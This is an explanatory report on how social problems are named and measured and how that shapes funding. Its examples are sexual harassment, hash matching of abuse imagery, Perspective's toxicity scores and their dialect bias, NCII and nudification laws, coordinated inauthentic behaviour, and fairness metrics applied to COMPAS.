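# How dividing up and naming problems steered which AI harms got funded

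## What it means to divide up and name a problem

Before a government, foundation or company can fund work on a social problem, someone has to decide which events count as cases of it, what to call it, what causes it, and how to tell whether it is getting worse. Political scientists call this problem definition. Worries about AI and online platforms have been defined this way several times. Abuse on social media became, among other things, "hate speech" and "toxicity". Unease about software that helps decide who gets a loan or a prison sentence became "algorithmic fairness". The fear that machines might escape human control became "AI safety" and "AI alignment". People now write grant applications under these labels, and legislators have put some of them into law.

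It is unclear whether the labels affected funding. One view is that labels steer money because funders can pay only for what they can describe, so whatever the description leaves out gets too little. The main rival view is that people choose labels after deciding what to fund for other reasons, such as a foundation's trust in certain researchers or a minister's wish to be seen acting after a scandal. Comparing the two views requires some terms, which are easier to learn from an example unrelated to computers.

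### How "sexual harassment" got its name

A diffuse concern is a worry that many people share but that has no agreed boundary, cause, measure or owner. American women in the early 1970s had such a concern about how their bosses treated them. In the autumn of 1974, Lin Farley, a journalist teaching a course on women and work at Cornell University, asked her students about their jobs and found that every one of them had quit or lost a job because of how men behaved there. Soon afterwards Carmita Wood, a 44-year-old mother of four, came to Farley's programme for help. She had become ill from fending off a Cornell professor's advances, resigned as his assistant, and then failed to get unemployment pay. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005), a history of the campaign against such behaviour with documents from the period, reports that none of the women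 had told anyone before. Farley told On the Media in 2017 that without a name for it, "we didn't know we were all talking about the same thing".

Carving is deciding which parts of such a concern count as one problem and which fall outside it. Farley wanted the problem to include everything from remarks to forced sex. A second group, the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide where the problem ended and rape began. In August 1976 it surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's groups. Every one that answered had taken calls about sexual coercion at work, and none had a programme for it. The Alliance at first hoped the crisis centres would take the problem on, then concluded that it was a separate one and opened its own hotline. Women in mining and construction pushed the boundary in another direction, because their trouble was often with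 co-workers who wanted them gone. In one Kentucky case, miners stripped a female colleague and covered her in grease. A definition that covered only bosses who demand sex in return for a job would have excluded her case.

Once a problem has been separated from others, a name lets people cite it, search for it, fund work on it or legislate on it. Farley and her colleagues Susan Meyer and Karen Sauvigné settled on "sexual harassment" while preparing publicity for a public meeting in Ithaca, New York, on 4 May 1975 (others may have used the phrase a little earlier). Farley remembers it as the closest they could get. About 275 women attended, and by August the phrase was in a *New York Times* headline. But people can use the same name and still disagree about what it covers. Wisconsin's 1978 law reached only employers who made job benefits conditional on sexual contact, while Michigan's 1980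 law was broad.

A frame is an account of what kind of problem something is, and so of who ought to fix it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, examines frames because they are "a form of public culture", whereas one person's interpretation is private. The activists who adopted the name "sexual harassment" framed the problem in different ways. Farley blamed patriarchy. Several members of the Alliance also blamed capitalism and racism, and the group often described harassment as violence against women. Plaintiffs called it sex discrimination, and the employers they sued called it bad manners. The choice of frame affected which remedies made sense. If harassment is discrimination, a woman can sue her employer under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids sex discrimination in employment. If it is a by-product of capitalism, a lawsuit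 will not do much. The Alliance, which had doubts about the courts, put its effort into counselling and education.

Computer scientists use "framing" a little differently. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes a "framing trap", in which researchers define the system they study too narrowly, leaving out part of what matters for fairness or safety. This report treats that mistake as part of dividing up a problem rather than naming it, because it concerns where the boundaries are drawn.

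Operationalisation replaces a concept with something countable, such as a labelled dataset, a metric or a threshold. The first large count of sexual harassment was the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Sexual Harassment in the Federal Workplace* (1981). A House of Representatives subcommittee requested it in late 1979. According to the Board, it was given the task because it was independent and already studied the civil service. The survey broke the concept into behaviours, including pressure for sexual favours, deliberate touching, suggestive looks and sexual jokes, and asked respondents whether they would call each one harassment.

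Government Executive's *Is It Sexual Harassment?* (1999) compares answers from 1980 and 1994. In 1980, 42% of men and 54% of women considered a co-worker's sexual teasing and jokes to be harassment; by 1994, 64% and 77% did. The share of men who said the same of a co-worker's pressure for sexual favours rose from 65% to 93%. Opinion about a supervisor's suggestive letters hardly changed, since 87% of men and 93% of women already considered them harassment in 1980. People therefore continued to count more behaviour as sexual harassment for years after the term was established, though the figures cannot show why. These opinions were never the legal test, and in a later *Update on Sexual Harassment in the Federal Workplace* the Board warns readers not to treat its list of behaviours as a list of violations, because whether behaviour is illegal depends on circumstances and context.

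### Which problems get through

Most grievances never get as far as a federal survey. The standard sociological account of why is Hilgartner and Bosk's *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), which treats public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in arenas such as courts, legislatures, newspapers, films, religious groups and research communities. Every arena has a limited carrying capacity, because newspapers have limited space, committees have limited hours and staff, and citizens have limited compassion. Problems are more likely to get attention if they are dramatic or novel, or if they fit the political mood or the electoral calendar. Success in one arena can also lead to success in another, as when press coverage of a 1977 meeting in New York prompted calls to the Alliance. The amount of harm a problem causes poorly predicts how much attention it gets. Shaimaa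 and Bialous (2023) take this point from the model in *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States* to explain why their own subject gets so little notice. The result is a steep hierarchy, which Hudson's *Celebrity status* quotes in summary: a few celebrity problems, a larger group that professionals and activists keep alive, and a majority on the margins.

Definitions of the same problem also compete. For *Political prioritization and the competing definitions of adolescent pregnancy in Kenya*, Onono, Rutherford and colleagues (2020) interviewed 14 people from government, charities and religious bodies. Health officials treated teenage pregnancy much like a disease to be prevented and treated. Politicians saw it as harmful to the economy. Some communities considered it a moral failing unless the girl married. The resulting policy was confused, with a proposal to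 lower the age of consent from 18 to 16 while rules denied 16-year-olds contraception. Onono and colleagues think the disagreement over definitions helped keep the issue off the political agenda. They may be right, but 14 interviews about one issue in one country cannot rule out other reasons.

They also describe carrying capacity as a zero-sum game, but there is evidence against this. *The rise and fall of global health issues* (Smith, Shiffman and colleagues, 2021) compared 2019 with 2020 in five arenas (foreign aid, the drug industry, scientific research, news media and civil society) to see whether Covid-19 had pushed out HIV/AIDS, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease. It had not done so consistently. Changes in the indicators for those three diseases ranged from a 21% fall to a 41% rise. Smaller diseases may have fared worse, but arenas can evidently grow, so one category can gain without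 another losing.

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes what happens before a grievance competes for attention. A person first tells herself that an experience has injured her (naming), then holds somebody responsible (blaming), then asks that party for a remedy (claiming). Shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years took trouble breathing for granted. They could not blame an employer or a manufacturer and ask for compensation until they saw it as an injury. Most injuries never get past these early stages, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* (Hammerslev), which examined 572 articles that use or cite the scheme, found that people also move back and forth between the stages.

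Naming in this sense is private recognition. Coining a public label is a different act, though in Ithaca the two happened within months of each other. Blaming matters more for what gets funded. Felstiner and colleagues set aside complaints about things like the weather or inflation because there is no one to hold at fault. Structural harm, which arises from interactions among many systems, firms and people rather than from one faulty system, is much like inflation in this respect. People may feel it keenly but have no one to bring a claim against.

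People who disagree about a problem can still work together under a shared name for it once it has a public one. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, explain how, using the early history of a zoology museum at Berkeley. The museum depended on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and a rich patron, who wanted different things but could mostly agree on preserving California's nature. The collectors' maps of the state showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps had the same outline but were filled in with ecological "life zones". Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, used this limited agreement to raise money. Star and Griesemer call "California" a boundary object, meaning that each group could adapt it to its own purposes while all of them still recognised it.

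Star later complained, in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, that readers had focused on the flexible meaning of boundary objects and ignored the rest of the idea. The groups using a boundary object must also share working arrangements, such as the standard form that Grinnell's amateurs filled in when they obtained an animal. Some people must also go back and forth between the loose common version and the stricter local ones. A vague word that several groups use without such arrangements is not a boundary object.

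### From concern to funding

The route from a worry to a budget has six steps, which recur in content moderation, algorithmic fairness and AI safety.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Scattered experiences and fears | A sense that other people share them | Nobody in particular |
| Boundary | The shared worry | A rough list of what counts and what does not | Activists, researchers, plaintiffs, or a firm that needs a rule |
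| Name | The bounded problem | A label that others can cite and search for | Whoever coins it, and everyone who copies it |
| Measure | The label and some agreed instances | A count, dataset, metric or threshold | Survey designers, statisticians, engineers |
| Call for proposals | The label, usually with a measure | A list of topics, with money attached | Donors and their programme staff |
| Law or remit | The label, with evidence and political pressure | A legal duty, an office or a public budget | Legislators, judges, regulators |

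A call for proposals is a funder's published invitation to apply, and it usually lists the topics the funder wants. The last step is policy uptake, when a category enters a law, an official remit or a public budget. Measurement influences both, because a problem with a number attached looks tractable, or open to progress with the methods, people and money available. Sometimes the problem is tractable, but sometimes people can improve the number without making progress on the problem.

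In real histories, the steps happen out of order. Federal courts began ruling on sexual harassment before anyone in Ithaca had named it; the first of six early district court opinions dates from August 1974. Three of the six plaintiffs were Black women who knew the law on racial discrimination and reasoned from it. The survey grew out of the congressional inquiry of 1979, well after the name had spread. The closest thing to a call for proposals was the subcommittee's request to the Board. Having official guidelines also did not guarantee the money to enforce them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines against harassment survived a Senate hearing in 1981 intact, but, as Baker recounts, the Reagan administration's efforts to weaken the commission hampered enforcement for the rest of the decade.

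These dates give the rival view some support. Plaintiffs evidently did not need the phrase to sue, and it did not win judges over quickly. Three of the four district court opinions that followed the Ithaca meeting still went against the woman. Appeals courts changed direction in 1977, and in 1986 the Supreme Court held that Title VII covers both a boss's sexual demands and a hostile working environment. Baker gives the activists and their press coverage part of the credit for the 1977 reversals. That is plausible, but the argument from race law had reached the judges separately, and timing alone cannot show how much each contributed. There is a stronger case that the name led to the survey, because it is hard to see what a House subcommittee could have asked anyone to count in 1974, when hardly anyone had said which behaviours belonged together.

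One success story would not settle the matter. Best (2015) observes in *Beyond Case Studies* that most research on how social problems arise consists of single case studies. Problems that gained recognition are easier to study than those that never did. Testing the rival view also requires studying concerns that were never named and concerns that were named but not funded.

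## How online abuse became categories that software can detect

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, pictures and accounts an online service removes, hides or leaves alone. Services usually have too much material for people to check by hand. In 2017 a team at the *New York Times* was reading an average of 11,000 reader comments a day, and the paper could still allow comments on only about a tenth of its articles, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which announced a tool to speed up the work. People deciding what counted as online abuse therefore had a strong reason to prefer definitions that software could apply. That preference did little harm where the software only had to find copies of a picture that a person had already judged, but much more where it had to judge an insult.

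### Copies of known pictures

Lawyers and police used to call pictures of child sexual abuse "child pornography". Child protection groups disliked the phrase because pornography suggests performers who agreed to take part. ICMEC Australia's *Words Matter* (2023) lists it under "do not say" because a child can never consent. The replacement, "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM), was already in use when a working group of 18 organisations adopted guidelines on terms in 2016. According to Infogreen's *Luxembourg*, Interpol promised to recommend the guidelines to police in its 190 member countries. The second edition is *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025), from ECPAT, an international network of children's groups. *Terminological Developments in the Criminalization of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Dąbrowska, 2025) describes the same change in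 international and EU law, though the US federal criminal code still uses "child pornography".

The new name did not make the material any easier to find. Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, began developing the detection tool PhotoDNA in 2009, seven years before the guidelines, and an account of the tool from Microsoft still refers to "child pornography investigations". A decision about boundaries mattered more. Staff at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such material in the United States, were reviewing 250,000 images a week, and many were pictures that investigators had seen before. Microsoft and NCMEC went after those copies and left new pictures aside. The matching has five steps:

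1. An analyst looks at a picture and confirms that it is illegal.
2. Software converts the picture to black and white, divides it into squares and measures the shading in each. The resulting numbers are the picture's hash, or digital fingerprint.
3. NCMEC or a similar body adds the hash to a list and shares the list with companies, which never need the picture itself.
4. When a user uploads a picture, the company's software computes a hash in the same way and compares it with the list.
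5. If two hashes are close enough, the software flags a match, and the company can block the upload and report it.

An ordinary file hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, but a PhotoDNA hash changes only a little, so a resized or recoloured copy should still match. According to *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, a technical study of the algorithm, this has made PhotoDNA one of the most widely used tools of its kind. Hashes of this type sometimes match for different images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that hashes abuse images, reports in its annual review that grids of preview images can match harmless repeating patterns. A person decides what counts as abuse in the first step, so the software never has to.

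The method cannot find a new photograph until somebody has seen it and added its hash to the list. The same limit applies to AI-generated pictures, because each one is new, and a livestream may leave no file to compare. End-to-end encryption also prevents a company from hashing files on its servers, because it cannot read them there, as Farid discusses in SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021).

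Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them, fits such categories worst. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites an analysis of 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children. Much of the talk was praise, small talk and questions about the child's life, which a word filter would not flag. The paper gives the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about "our chats", which could come from an unknown adult isolating a victim or an older sibling planning a surprise present. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public grooming dataset, in any language, that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same message. Although the example is valid regardless of who presents it, two of the three work for a vendor in this field and so have an interest in the gap.

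American law developed in a similar order. Companies must report CSAM when they become aware of it, though they don't have to search for it. Congress didn't extend the reporting duty to the online enticement of children until 2024.

### Comments and "toxicity"

Gamergate was a harassment campaign against women in the video game world that began in 2014. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective API, the best-known tool for scoring comments, to a meeting between some of the campaign's targets and staff at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The staff concluded that abuse silences people by making them give up on conversations. Their tool scores text for "toxicity", which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

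The psychologist John Suler wrote of "toxic disinhibition" online in 2004, before Jigsaw used the word (Bortone and Pasta, 2026, *From Hate Speech to Toxicity*). He was explaining why people behave badly on the internet, whereas Jigsaw treated toxicity as a property of a piece of text. This left out much of what had happened to the women at that meeting, who had faced many senders over a long period. Perspective scores one comment at a time and takes no account of who wrote it or what came before.

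To train the main English model, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw combined their answers into a single label. Software then converted each word into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and a neural network learned which combinations of words went with which labels. The network gives each new comment a score between 0 and 1. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, uses the example "You are an idiot", where a score of 0.8 is supposed to mean that eight in ten people would find the comment toxic. Each website chooses its own threshold for hiding a comment or sending it to a moderator.

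Perspective's toxicity score does not really measure what its public definition describes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the instructions let raters count a comment that was either. Jigsaw also normalised the scores against a sample in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in a normal comment section. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey-based test of toxicity classifiers, only half of the participants agreed with Perspective about comments it rated 90% likely to be toxic. The idea that toxicity drives people away is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

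Google's Perspective, a free tool that scores text for toxicity, arrived in 2017, the year Germany passed a law requiring large platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The law relied on offences in the German criminal code and did not mention toxicity, but it increased demand for automated detection. Toxicity was easier to detect than a crime, and Google could supply a score for it. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Developers of language models used it to filter training text and then to grade what the finished models wrote, so a mistake in filtering could go unnoticed in grading.

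Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Researchers will then be unable to rerun old measurements. These were already unstable because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version histories. Hartmann and colleagues describe one check in which rescoring a standard set of prompts with a later version cut the number that counted as toxic by 49%. They have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that others can still study what the tool did.

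### Whose comments the software flagged

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train detectors, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. Crowd workers had labelled both. The paper used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans though not exclusive to them. That probability correlated with the label "offensive" in the first collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (r = 0.35).

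Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection to see whether it would pick up the pattern. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as "offensive", compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly applied the label "abusive" at rates of 26% and 4.5%, respectively. They also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, and found that tweets by Black authors were about 1.5 times as likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive".

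A further experiment suggested that the raters were part of the cause. Workers judged whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, giving five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. When they saw only the text, 42.5% of their ratings of African American English tweets were a definite yes. The share fell to 33% when workers also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's probable race. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

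The large error rates came from classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained, and the evidence on Perspective is more mixed. In their examples, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. But in a random sample of 100,000 tweets, the correlation between its scores and African American English was only about 0.06. The bias existed, but its average effect was probably smaller on everyday tweets than in collections that researchers had built partly by searching for offensive words. All these comparisons assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

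Jigsaw had already tried to fix a related fault in early versions of Perspective, which scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because words like "gay" appeared so often in abusive training comments. Its researchers listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data as examples of harmless text. Rieder and Skop report that this worked for the chosen terms. It left open the question of who chooses the terms, and a dialect is harder to list than a set of identity terms.

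Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, instead trained a classifier to detect toxicity while penalising it for relying on signs of dialect. False positives on African American English fell substantially, with little loss of overall performance. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) compared several such repairs, with less encouraging results, and found that correcting the labels worked better than adjusting a model trained on bad ones. But correcting labels means deciding whose judgement is correct. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The raters' race made no difference to their ratings of those posts.

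Perspective also scores text inconsistently across languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. *Toxic Bias* (2023), by contrast, found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than it should. This casts doubt on studies comparing countries, including one that had found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones.

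Newer software has not closed the gap. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, including two recent models built to screen the inputs and outputs of chatbots. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling hateful messages from similar-looking harmless ones. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

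### Intimate images and consent

The phrase "revenge porn" also suggested a willing performer and a motive that many offenders do not have. People also post private sexual pictures of others for money, attention or a joke. In 2014 the American law professors Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks argued for making "nonconsensual pornography" a crime, and Canadian officials had already written of the "non-consensual distribution of intimate images". The British legal scholars Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley later proposed a broader term, "image-based sexual abuse". Many companies settled on "non-consensual intimate imagery", or NCII, which no single person seems to have coined.

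All of these names depend on whether the person in the picture consented, which neither software nor a hotline analyst can determine from the picture alone. That person therefore has to take the first step of the matching routine. StopNCII.org, which a British charity launched with Meta in 2021, lets adults compute a hash on their own device and send only the hash to participating companies, which then look for copies.

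The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, follows the same pattern. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group led by Franks that had long campaigned for a criminal law, objected that people could misuse the removal rule to suppress lawful material. Platforms have a reason to delete images before checking requests carefully, because they have only two days to decide and can be penalized for not acting.

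Matching does not help much against "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, because every output is a new picture. EU lawmakers therefore targeted the software itself. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package to simplify its AI rules. Sexualised fakes from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, then caused public anger, and negotiators agreed in May 2026 to add a ban to the package, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported. The resulting regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

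The ban covers systems whose purpose is to make such images, and systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). The second part matters because it covers general image generators. Possible safeguards include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

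The AI Act ban quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, applies to realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without that person's explicit consent. Read literally, the ban seems to leave out a fake image of a colleague in a bikini, however humiliating. Its definition of child abuse material comes from a 2011 directive, where the defined term was "child pornography", so news coverage can adopt a new name while the legal definition stays the same.

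The Grok scandal explains why lawmakers acted when they did better than the name does, since campaigners had been using similar names for about a decade. But the earlier work on consent does seem to have shaped what lawmakers wrote. A ban on "revenge porn" apps would have made little sense, because people who use these apps often aren't seeking revenge.

### Accounts that act together

After the 2016 US election, Facebook faced complaints about "fake news" and about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that had used fake accounts to reach American voters. Policing fake news would have required the company to rule on what was true. It used a different test in July 2018, when it removed 32 pages and accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior" and declined to say who was behind them (Facebook, 2018). That December, Gleicher (2018), the company's head of cybersecurity policy,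 explained in a video what the term meant and how it differed from fake news. Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defines it as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate "where fake accounts are central to the operation".

Investigators could now look for signs that accounts shared an operator, whatever the accounts were posting. The *Third Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) from Meta, formerly Facebook, describes a network that wrote mainly in Arabic, Farsi and Russian but was most active during American office hours. It praised the US military and criticised Iran, China and Russia. Meta linked it to people associated with the US military and removed it. The removal would have been much harder to defend under a test based on content, because many of the posts expressed opinions that anyone may hold. By May 2021 Facebook had counted more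 than 150 such campaigns in more than 50 countries, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021).

Facebook itself provided most of the money behind this category. Public and charitable funding went more often to research on "misinformation", a looser word that later became a political target. Something close to Facebook's test entered European law in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large platforms to consider how "inauthentic use" of their services adds to the risks they must assess.

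Outsiders found the policy hard to check. *Hoodwinked* (2020), by ISD, a London research group on extremism and disinformation, calls it "somewhat cloaked in mystery". After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, an internal Facebook review found that the company had little policy for real people who organise harm under their own names, as many in the "Stop the Steal" movement had. The existing policy was enforceable because it applied only where there was fakery, but this left such groups out, so later that year Facebook created a second category, "coordinated social harm", and announced measures against it.

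### The argument over narrow definitions

The companies' simplest argument is scale. Jigsaw accepted that human moderators guide discussions best, but there are too few of them. Many news sites had responded by closing their comments, and a crude filter may be better than no discussion. Companies also want different moderators to reach the same decision about the same post. A firm that faces a fine of up to 7% of its turnover needs to know in advance what counts as a breach. Users benefit from that certainty too, because platforms that are unsure what the law forbids tend to remove too much.

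These arguments support some categories much better than others. "A copy of this picture" and "an account pretending to be someone else" are narrow, and two people can usually agree on whether they apply. "Toxicity" is easy to compute but very broad. *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises interviews by Anna Gibson, Niall Docherty and Tarleton Gillespie with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups. The moderators had no consistent idea of what "toxic" meant, and some applied it to a remark, others to a person or a whole group. Gibson and colleagues add that the word suits platforms because it lets them present themselves as diagnosing an illness in their users instead of answering for how they built the service.

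Bortone and Pasta complain more specifically that toxicity, unlike hate speech, need not refer to any group. "Hate speech" came out of human rights law and refers to attacks on people for characteristics such as race or religion. Under toxicity, an insult between equals and a slur against a minority differ only in score. In their account, the need to measure harm determined which parts of it people could see and treat. Perspective fits this description well, since it overlooked Gamergate's pattern of many senders yet penalised some of the minorities that abusers target. It is less clear that hate speech would have been a better category. Its legal definitions depend heavily on context, and Bortone and Pasta concede that toxicity catches harmful speech that does not meet them.

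Hartmann and colleagues want the next generation of tools to take account of who is speaking, who the target is and what was said earlier. They admit that this means collecting more personal data, often about the people most at risk. Software would need the identities of both sender and recipient, and the rest of their conversation, to distinguish the stranger's message to a 13-year-old from the sibling's.

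## How discrimination by algorithms became a set of measurements

Employers, lenders and courts use software to help decide whom to interview, lend to or release before trial. If the software treats one racial group worse than another, a civil rights lawyer would call it discrimination, while computer scientists call it algorithmic bias. Since about 2011, computer scientists have written mathematical definitions of the opposite, algorithmic fairness. These definitions let outsiders test particular products and gave funders and legislators something specific to pay for or require. Some of the definitions contradict each other, and New York City put into law one of the easiest to compute, though it had already been judged inadequate in the field's founding paper.

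### Counting discrimination before "fairness"

American law already had a way to measure discrimination. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that a hiring test can be illegal if it screens out far more Black applicants than white ones and has no bearing on the job, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Federal agencies later adopted the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard.

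Criminal courts had no comparable routine for risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. A 2013 review covered 19 such tools, and one of the researchers could not find any substantial set of US studies on whether the scores were racially biased. US Attorney General Eric Holder asked the Sentencing Commission to look into the question, but the commission later said it was not doing so. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the investigative news organisation ProPublica, recounts this history. It also credits a small 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release programme, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army found that a commercial tool had wrongly rated 42.7% of the African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. ProPublica borrowed his method, which had been available for ten years before it caused a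 scandal in 2016.

Computer scientists came to the subject through advertising. Cynthia Dwork, then at Microsoft, and four colleagues released *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) and presented it at a conference in 2012. Their principle is that a system should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task at hand. To make this exact, they assume a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that states how different persons x and y are for that purpose. The system M gives each person a set of probabilities, such as a 70% chance of seeing a job advertisement. It is fair if

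D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people, where D is the statistical distance between their probabilities. When there are only two outcomes, D is just the gap between the two chances. If two job seekers are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of seeing the advertisement, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

Dwork and her colleagues contrast this with statistical parity, which requires the same share of each group to get the good outcome. Parity is easy to check, but an employer could satisfy it by interviewing the strongest men and deliberately choosing weak women, then cite the women's results as a reason to hire fewer of them. They prove that their condition guarantees parity only when the two groups as a whole are close together under the chosen distance. For other cases, they propose a form of "fair affirmative action" that forces parity while giving up as little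 individual fairness as possible.

The definition depends on d, the distance between two people, which mathematics cannot supply. Someone has to decide how far apart two loan applicants are if one has a lower income because employers discriminated against her parents. The definition turned that old argument into one about how to choose d, without settling it.

According to *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), an essay in The Intercept by a former MIT Media Lab researcher, Dwork had long been concerned about discriminatory advertising. Her managers at Microsoft reportedly encouraged her research on fairness because the company was building an advertising system and saw an advantage in a service "free of regulatory problems". This is one interviewer's account of a conversation, and Microsoft declined to comment on it. If it is right, Microsoft was paying for research on fairness before the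 subject had a conference or a settled name.

The conference came out of a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, one of Dwork's co-authors, organised the first workshop in Montreal in December 2014. The conference began separately in New York in 2018 as FAT*, and its organisers later renamed it FAccT.

### COMPAS and its errors

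COMPAS is a risk assessment tool from Northpointe. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, using 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the news story that accompanied the analysis, Northpointe would not disclose how it calculated the scores. But outsiders could still compare the scores with what happened afterwards.

ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. It matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. A reoffender was anyone with a new arrest within two years, leaving aside traffic tickets and some minor offences. ProPublica counted any score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk. It had two years of records for 7,214 people, and most of them were Black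 or white:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica built its story on two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk score, while COMPAS missed white reoffenders far more often than Black ones. The gap remained when ProPublica raised the cut-off and counted only scores of 8 or more. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

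Northpointe rejected the analysis, arguing that a given score means roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race (quoted in *Fairness in machine learning*, 2020). The last row of the table supports this, since the difference between 63% and 59% is small and slightly favours Black defendants. The two sides largely agreed about the numbers, but ProPublica asked what happens to a person who is not going to reoffend, while Northpointe asked what a judge can infer from a score.

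*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had failed to apply its two-year cut-off properly to reoffenders, so it kept too many of them in its data. Correcting this mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the share of flagged people who reoffended, but it hardly affects the error rates the story relied on.

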